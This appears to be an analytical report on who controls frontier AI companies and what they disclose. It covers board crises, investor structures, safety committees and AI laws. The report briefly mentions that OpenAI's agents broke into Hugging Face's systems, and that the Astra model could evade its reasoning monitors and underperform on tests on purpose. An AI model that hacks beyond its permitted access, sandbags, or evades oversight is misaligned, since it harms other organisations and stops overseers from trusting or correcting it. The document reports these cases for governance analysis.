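China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations in companies, including private ones, and requires companies to give them the "necessary conditions" for their activities. The party's constitution calls for an organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members.

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution gives party organisations a leading role in state-owned companies, where they discuss major business decisions. Their role in private companies is weaker. There, they guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, lead the trade union, and promote the company's "healthy development". The constitution does not give them the power to appoint a private company's directors or veto a product.

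The Company Law covers companies incorporated in mainland China, so it applies directly to DeepSeek and Zhipu. The listed parents of Alibaba and MiniMax are Cayman Islands companies, so the law applies only to their mainland subsidiaries. A Communist Party organisation can therefore exist in a subsidiary without any formal link to the parent's board, which foreign shareholders help elect.

Much less is known about what party organisations do at these companies. Alibaba has had a party committee for more than a decade. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax each employ hundreds of people in a country with about 100 million party members, so each very probably has the three members needed to form a party organisation. Their ownership records and lists of directors wouldn't show whether one exists, let alone whether it has influenced a decision about a model.

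The party's influence may go well beyond its legal role. Executives who are party members are subject to party discipline, and officials can use a company's party secretary as an informal channel. This could make a developer more cautious about the government's concerns, which certainly include political content and might include catastrophic risks. A party organisation is a poor substitute for an independent director because it answers to the party and doesn't report to the public.

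Chinese rules on research ethics come closer to requiring a safety committee. Since December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics review committee, which can refuse to approve projects. It must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. These rules go further than anything Delaware law requires of a company's internal structure, but the company appoints the members, and outsiders can rarely see how they make decisions.

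### Mistral and its investors

Mistral's largest known shareholder is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of the company, according to RTTNews' *ASML partners with Mistral AI to boost innovation*. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion. If Mistral issued new shares for all of that money, the investors in this round received about 14% of the company, and ASML's stake would have fallen to about 9.4% unless it bought some of the new shares.

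Samsung, the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund led Mistral's 2026 funding round, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Mistral's earlier investors include the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, as École Polytechnique reported in 2025. Press accounts of the latest round do not give each investor's current stake in Mistral.

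The European Commission is the main investor in the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to Realtid's *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*. The Commission also enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, so through the fund it now has a financial interest in a company it regulates. The Swedish investment firm EQT manages the fund, which partly separates the Commission's roles as investor and regulator. China's government has a similar conflict of interest at DeepSeek.

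Reports differ on whether ASML has a seat on Mistral's board. The Decoder reported in *ASML becomes the largest shareholder in Mistral AI* that it would get one. ASML says its seat is on Mistral's Strategic Committee, with "an advisory role" in strategy and technology decisions. It gave the seat to its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen.

French company law probably explains the confusion. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of company that must have a president but need not have a board. Its articles can create other bodies and give them whatever powers the shareholders agree on. A strategic committee may therefore act much like a board, with power to block major decisions, or it may only give advice. ASML's wording suggests that its own seat, at least, is advisory.

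A private French company must file its articles, its president's name and its annual accounts with a public register. Small companies can keep some of their accounts confidential, but Mistral, which expects more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, is far too large to qualify. It doesn't have to publish a full list of its shareholders, and France has restricted public access to its register of people who own or control more than 25% of a company. Investors can also put vetoes and rights to appoint committee members in a private shareholders' agreement, which the company doesn't have to file. Outsiders who read Mistral's articles may therefore still not know who can block its managers' decisions. Mistral's finance chief told Reuters in September that the company was not discussing a stock market listing, so it is unlikely to publish a prospectus with this information soon.

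## What happened when these boards were tested?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back five days later, although nobody had the legal power to overrule them. No other board of a frontier AI company is known to have tried to remove its chief executive, so much of what outsiders know about how these boards behave under pressure comes from this one episode. A few later decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic provide further evidence, but it is harder to tell who made them.

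### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI's business. The directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. They told Altman on a video call that did not include Brockman.

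The directors' public statement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It included no examples. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, reconstruct what followed, mostly from press reports:

- **17 November:** The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit business, had only a few minutes' notice.
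- **18 and 19 November:** Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the directors to reinstate Altman. They refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.
- **20 November:** About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.
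- **22 November:** The board gave in. Altman got his job back but not his board seat. D'Angelo stayed, the other directors left, and two new ones joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

During the dispute, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. This was a legally reasonable answer, because the directors served the nonprofit's mission and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. But after the staff letter, destroying the company would have meant that most of its researchers carried on with the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them.

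The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also noted that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board. The directors who commissioned the review were appointed under the settlement that brought him back, so outsiders have good reason to want the full report.

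### What former directors said under oath

Some of the people involved testified in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than to any single act. Murati's testimony was similar. Toner also said that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. CBS News reported that McCauley also testified about the dismissal.

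This evidence supports WilmerHale's finding that trust had broken down, but it also makes the firm's distinction between trust and safety look artificial. If directors can't believe what the chief executive tells them, they can't judge whether a product is safe, even if they have no complaint about any particular product. And a board that learns about a launch from social media can't delay it.

The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned. Sutskever has since founded a competitor but also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control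 to his children.

On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). They were not asked whether the old board was right to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

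### The lesson that Fried and Reiter draw from Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter see the 2023 crisis as an example of a wider problem. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profits and then let people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors. The guardians are the Foundation's directors at OpenAI and the trustees at Anthropic.

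Fried and Reiter argue that a company can't reward guardians for achieving "benefit to humanity" the way it rewards managers for higher profits, because it can't easily measure that benefit. Investors can't replace the guardians either. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little because they face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept this but add that guardians may also do too much. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", guardians hurt the investors and set back their own mission.

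Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to give it an unusual board. Nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors, who chose one another, and Unilever could not remove them. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

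The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, which made the sales the board had tried to end more secure than before.

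The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the directors' board, which forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 they asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's old board also caused two kinds of trouble. It nearly wiped out the investors, and afterwards Altman was still in charge while most of the directors had gone. Sutskever and Murati, whom the two scholars count among the most safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter propose an investor override, such as the supermajority clause in the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust. They call it a "kill switch" and expect it to deter trustees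 from provoking investors too far. They predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that other companies might copy Anthropic's arrangement if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

### Does the comparison hold?

The guardians in both examples failed because they had too little power. Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's directors by giving the Israeli business away. At OpenAI, the staff and Microsoft could take the company's most valuable asset, its people, somewhere else. An investor override would have protected the investors in each case, because the guardians would probably have backed down sooner, but it would not have helped the guardians achieve what they wanted. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this drawback, writing that the switch makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little.

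Poor preparation is another explanation for OpenAI's crisis. The directors gave Microsoft almost no warning and staff no evidence, and they replaced their interim chief executive after two days. Directors with the same legal powers might have succeeded if they had documented their complaints and lined up a successor whom employees respected. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused the crisis. They may be right, but such directors might also have ignored a chief executive who misled them, as long as the business was growing.

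The damage at Unilever is also hard to measure. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value soon after the announcement, but the company reported disappointing results at about the same time. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed bid for part of the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor, so the ice cream dispute was at most one of several causes. The paper's opening note also discloses that Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

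A bigger difference is who gets hurt when guardians do nothing. If Ben & Jerry's had kept selling ice cream as before, Unilever's shareholders would have been better off and few other people would have been physically affected, whereas a dangerous model released by OpenAI could kill people with no connection to the company. Investors' losses are therefore only part of what matters at an AI company. Fried and Reiter recognise that AI could be a major threat to humanity, and they say they don't know whether putting OpenAI's guardians beyond investors' control is good for society.

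The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust also defend the override, but they made the required supermajority grow over time because they thought the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter worry more about the people who hold the power. They expect little trouble at OpenAI soon, partly because the new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently from the old ones, but they think the risk grows over decades as unknown successors take over. The trust's designers would therefore make the override harder to use over time, while Fried and Reiter would expect investors to need it more.

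Anthropic's history only loosely fits the idea of a "predictable response". The company created its trust in June 2023, two years after the Ben & Jerry's announcement but five months before Altman's dismissal, so OpenAI's crisis can't have inspired the override. Fried and Reiter say only that the Ben & Jerry's case "can explain" the override, and they cite no evidence that its designers had that case in mind.

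Events since the paper appeared in May 2026 have also gone against its assumption that new share sales would dilute the seven co-founders and make it harder for them to block the override. Anthropic instead responded to the conflict between investors and mission by giving the founders their special share before it listed. As a result, outside investors may no longer be able to use the override without the founders.

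According to Fried and Reiter, who cite the OpenAI Group's charter, investors holding two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the Group's directors in any 12 months, or three people on a board of nine. The Foundation could immediately reappoint like-minded directors, so investors could embarrass it but not take control. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement.

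### Who made OpenAI's safety decisions in 2026?

OpenAI delayed or restricted its work several times in 2026. These decisions may show that its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, was doing its job, or managers may have made them and the committee only heard about them.

OpenAI's published accounts don't make clear whether its board or the committee had a role when the company slowed its AI development. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also paused internal work with its new model, Astra, where that work did not meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The slowdown may have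 been the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). *Path to Astra* attributes all of these decisions to "we" and mentions neither the board nor the committee.

The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September followed a similar pattern. OpenAI had concluded that the model was its first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, and restricted the most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, also refers only to what "we" did.

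The committee's role is easier to infer here. When OpenAI gave the committee its present form in 2024, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, as Peters reported. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, company leaders made release decisions on the advice of an internal group of employees, and the committee could review and reverse those decisions. If OpenAI followed these rules, the committee knew about Astra's test results and chose not to block the launch. It had four members at the time, and Paul Christiano joined six days later.

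On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Of the boards' decisions, this looks most like a veto, but managers can also shelve a model themselves, and it isn't clear whether the committee ordered this, agreed to it or learned of it afterwards.

| Decision | Did the committee decide? | Did it approve? | Was it informed? |
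|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | No evidence | No evidence | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Limited release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Unlikely under the 2025 framework | It did not block the release | Yes, if OpenAI followed its own rules |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Unclear | Unclear | Likely, but unconfirmed |

The committee's authority is also least certain over the pauses, because they concerned training rather than a release. Managers may have acted alone because only they clearly had the authority to pause training. That would be reassuring about the managers, but it would leave open what happens when managers don't want to stop.

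Astra's release is one decision that an overseer might have questioned. OpenAI disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When researchers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing to other tests in which Astra respected safety restrictions more often than the older model. This may well have been sensible, but the public record doesn't show whether the committee demanded more monitoring, accepted the evidence after hard questioning, or simply listened to a presentation.

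Kolter's testimony about delayed releases remains the best evidence that the committee acts. Delaying a release is also much safer than removing a popular chief executive, as the old board did, because employees who would resign over the removal are unlikely to resign over a two-week delay. Fried and Reiter pay little attention to this middle ground between doing too little and doing too much. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said his job covers the whole range of safety and security issues, including a chatbot's effects on mental health, and "not just" existential concerns.

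### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a rewritten version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously promised to pause work on a model it considered dangerous if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. They blame competition for the change.

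The board had to approve the change. Under the version of the policy then in force, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the directors approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees therefore had a right to give their opinion but could not veto the change. They are not known to have commented on it publicly.

The trust's influence over the board was also incomplete at that point. It had just gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, but Vas Narasimhan, one of the four, did not join until April, so the trust seems to have had at most three directors in place, short of a majority of the full board. Sources disagree about who they were. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei among the directors the trust had elected by April, and Chris Liddell among those elected by shareholders. The October forum post by loops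 lists Amodei among the directors elected by shareholders. If Fried and Reiter are right, Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, held one of the seats meant to provide a check on management.

Critics can reasonably say that the trustees did too little about the new policy. The trust exists to protect the mission from commercial pressure, yet Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise because of competition, and the trustees did not publicly object. They could have replaced the directors they had chosen afterwards, but there is no sign that they replaced any because of the policy.

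A respectable defence, however, is that if Anthropic paused alone while less careful companies carried on, the world might end up with equally dangerous models and fewer safeguards. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that when a company with guardians abandons a profitable project, rivals without them will take it up. The trustees may have accepted this reasoning, or argued against it and lost. Outsiders would know which if the trustees had made a short public statement.

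### Why a quiet board is hard to judge

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given guardians this kind of power over investors, and two of them have had a public crisis. The three arrangements have lasted about 36 years in total (25 at Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, almost eight at OpenAI and three and a half at Anthropic), which works out to one crisis for every 18 years of operation. That rate makes crises seem less frequent than "two out of three" does, but it is a rough calculation from very little data, and the companies have little in common.

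Crises also attract more attention than successful oversight does. In 2008 Ben & Jerry's chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say that they objected and that Unilever dropped the plan. If so, the board did what it was meant to do without a public dispute. Fried and Reiter take this account from the lawsuit that the directors filed 14 years later.

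Silence is weak evidence in either direction. Suppose an outsider thinks that a board is equally likely to be effective or passive. A passive board never clashes with management in public. An effective one settles most of its disputes privately, so there is, say, an 80% chance that it stays quiet over a given period too. After a quiet period, the chance that the board is effective falls only from 50% to 44%:

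(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

Minutes would be far more informative, because they would show whether directors asked for changes and whether managers made them. Companies rarely publish minutes, partly for good reasons, since directors might speak less freely and rivals would learn the company's plans. But OpenAI would reveal nothing about its models by reporting how often its safety committee had delayed a release. The public learned only through Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had delayed any.

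## What do the companies tell the public, and how do they compare?

No law specifically requires a frontier AI company to tell the public when its board or safety committee holds back a model. Outsiders must infer such decisions from three kinds of disclosure. Securities law requires listed companies to inform their investors. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish some safety documents and send others to officials. Companies also disclose information voluntarily, often in more detail than the law requires, but they can stop.

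### What securities law reveals

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic must file annual reports with the SEC. They have to describe the main risks to the business and the board's part in overseeing risk. They must also report certain events, such as a director's resignation or a serious cyberattack, within four business days. Anthropic's first annual report should be due by the end of March 2027, assuming its financial year matches the calendar year.

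Many of these duties cover only "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This can differ a great deal from what matters to everyone else. Suppose a company delays a model by two weeks because testers found it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the delay barely affects the year's revenue, the company may not have to mention it. But it would probably have to disclose a harmless bug that delayed its best-selling product by six months.

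The rule on cyberattacks has a similar gap, because it covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they put another company's systems at risk. A listed developer whose agents did the same might not have to report it under this rule, though it would have to disclose any resulting lawsuit large enough to matter to investors.

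Securities filings are much more informative about who controls a company than about the safety of its models. A company is liable for material false statements in a prospectus even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone, which gives it a strong reason to describe voting rights accurately. Companies typically warn investors that a model might cause serious harm, but rarely estimate how likely this is or list the models they have held back. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are private and don't have to publish these filings.

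### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

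A large developer must publish a safety framework. The framework must include the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its internal governance, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds that the framework must cover the security of unreleased models and plans for responding to incidents. The company must review its framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days.

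Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any outside involvement in them. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they can put all of this in a system card, which companies used to publish voluntarily.

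SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it happens in certain ways, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that encourages individual users to harm themselves falls outside the definition, even if this happens many times.

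Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or tampers with them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
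- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face isn't known to have injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes. A model can break into another company's computers without deceiving its developer in that way.

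A developer's incident report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. State officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill text in Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Models*. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names, so the public may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

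SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for these companies. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of around $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A developer can also rewrite a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic might have broken the law if it had ignored its old promise to pause dangerous work, but it avoided that problem by changing the promise in February 2026. The law therefore discourages companies from breaking commitments but also gives them a reason to make vague ones.

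### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It follows California's law much more closely than the original bill did. The final version replaced a computing-cost test with one based on $500 million in revenue and lowered the penalties (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*).

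New York will require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents to its Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Large developers will also have to publish a framework. The biggest difference from California is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

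An early report could give officials time to warn other developers about the same problem, though a company may not yet know what went wrong. New York partly allows for this by letting a developer that has reported an imminent danger within 24 hours file an amended report later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department will publish its own yearly report from 2028. Members of the public can't sue a developer for breaking the Act, as IRMI notes, so they depend on state officials to enforce it.

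### The EU's rules and code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, adopt a copyright policy and prepare technical documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

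The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

| Company | Position on the code, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed all of it |
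| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu | Not among the signatories |

Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it avoided the code's commitments on those subjects, but it still has duties on both under the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a company must write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. It has to publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than the public does.

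The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Developers publish | Framework and a report on each new model | The same | Training summary; some safety summaries |
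| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the EU's penalty would be expensive for a large developer. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

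### Safety frameworks

Nine companies appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of them had published safety frameworks. Microsoft, which the index doesn't cover, also has one. The institute's reviewers found large differences in who makes decisions about risk:

| Company | Framework | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | A Responsible Scaling Officer has responsibility for the policy, with some outside review |
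| OpenAI | Yes | Company leaders, who can overrule an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Unclear who could halt a release without executives' agreement |
| Meta | Yes | The framework gives the board no power over releases |
| xAI | Yes | No defined decision-maker or oversight body |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Zhipu | None published | |

By signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Zhipu promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. More than a year later, neither had published one. Because the commitments were voluntary, no regulator could fine them.

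The published frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon, but the company must also decide what counts as significant. A number would let outsiders compare test results with the promise, although nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks precisely.

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic had retreated from its promise to pause, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar commitments. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as voluntary safety rules weakening before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

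### System cards and incident reports

A system card is most useful if it comes out by the time people start using the model. In 2025, this often didn't happen. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card about six weeks later.

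Large developers that publish safety documents late now risk a fine in California. OpenAI released a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched in September 2026. Its GPT-6.2 models had a system card by mid-November, when Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* covered them as new releases. Anthropic has usually published its system cards on release day.

A system card published on time can still leave out important evidence. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the main model that the Future of Life Institute assessed. These trials compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. xAI had published no data on whether its model could automate AI research. For Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu, the reviewers found little or no risk assessment to judge.

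System cards also cover only released models. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, it had no duty to publish a transparency report because it had not released the model. The public therefore has the least information about shelved models, though these may be the cases where a company's safety process worked best.

Models in internal use get even less public scrutiny. OpenAI's staff were working with Astra weeks before its release. Only OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing finished "after some period of broad internal use". California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential.

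This is a serious gap if AI systems begin to automate AI research, as Paul Christiano fears, because that would happen inside the companies first. The public might see no official document about such a system until the company decided to sell it.

Public incident reports remain largely voluntary. OpenAI regularly describes malicious uses of its models that it has stopped, and it discussed the break-in at Hugging Face in *Path to Astra*. The reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its safety, because a company that looks harder for problems and discloses more of them will look less safe.

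### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two indexes try to turn this information into scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model is like, and how people use it after release. The 2025 index was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame reported its results in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

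| Company | Score, December 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| xAI | 14 | New |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies. IBM, which isn't a leading frontier developer, came first with 95 points. The average was about 41, down 17 points from 2024.

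Individual companies' scores changed less than that fall implies. The nine developers in both editions dropped by only about six points on average, from 55 to 49. Most of the rest came from changes in the sample. Five developers that averaged 63 points in 2024 were no longer in the index, and the four new ones averaged about 22. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy, so even the six-point fall may not mean that companies published less.

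In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare their own transparency reports, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

The index is better at showing what companies hide about their products than how they make safety decisions. Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. A company might have good reasons to keep these details from competitors, and publishing all of them would not necessarily reveal who can stop a release. The scores are also getting old, since they describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), and both companies have since released several newer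 ones.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and more directly about safety. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

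The changes below show how these results differ from those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Governance grades from that edition are in brackets.

| Company | Overall score | Change | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | B− | B (B−) | B+ |
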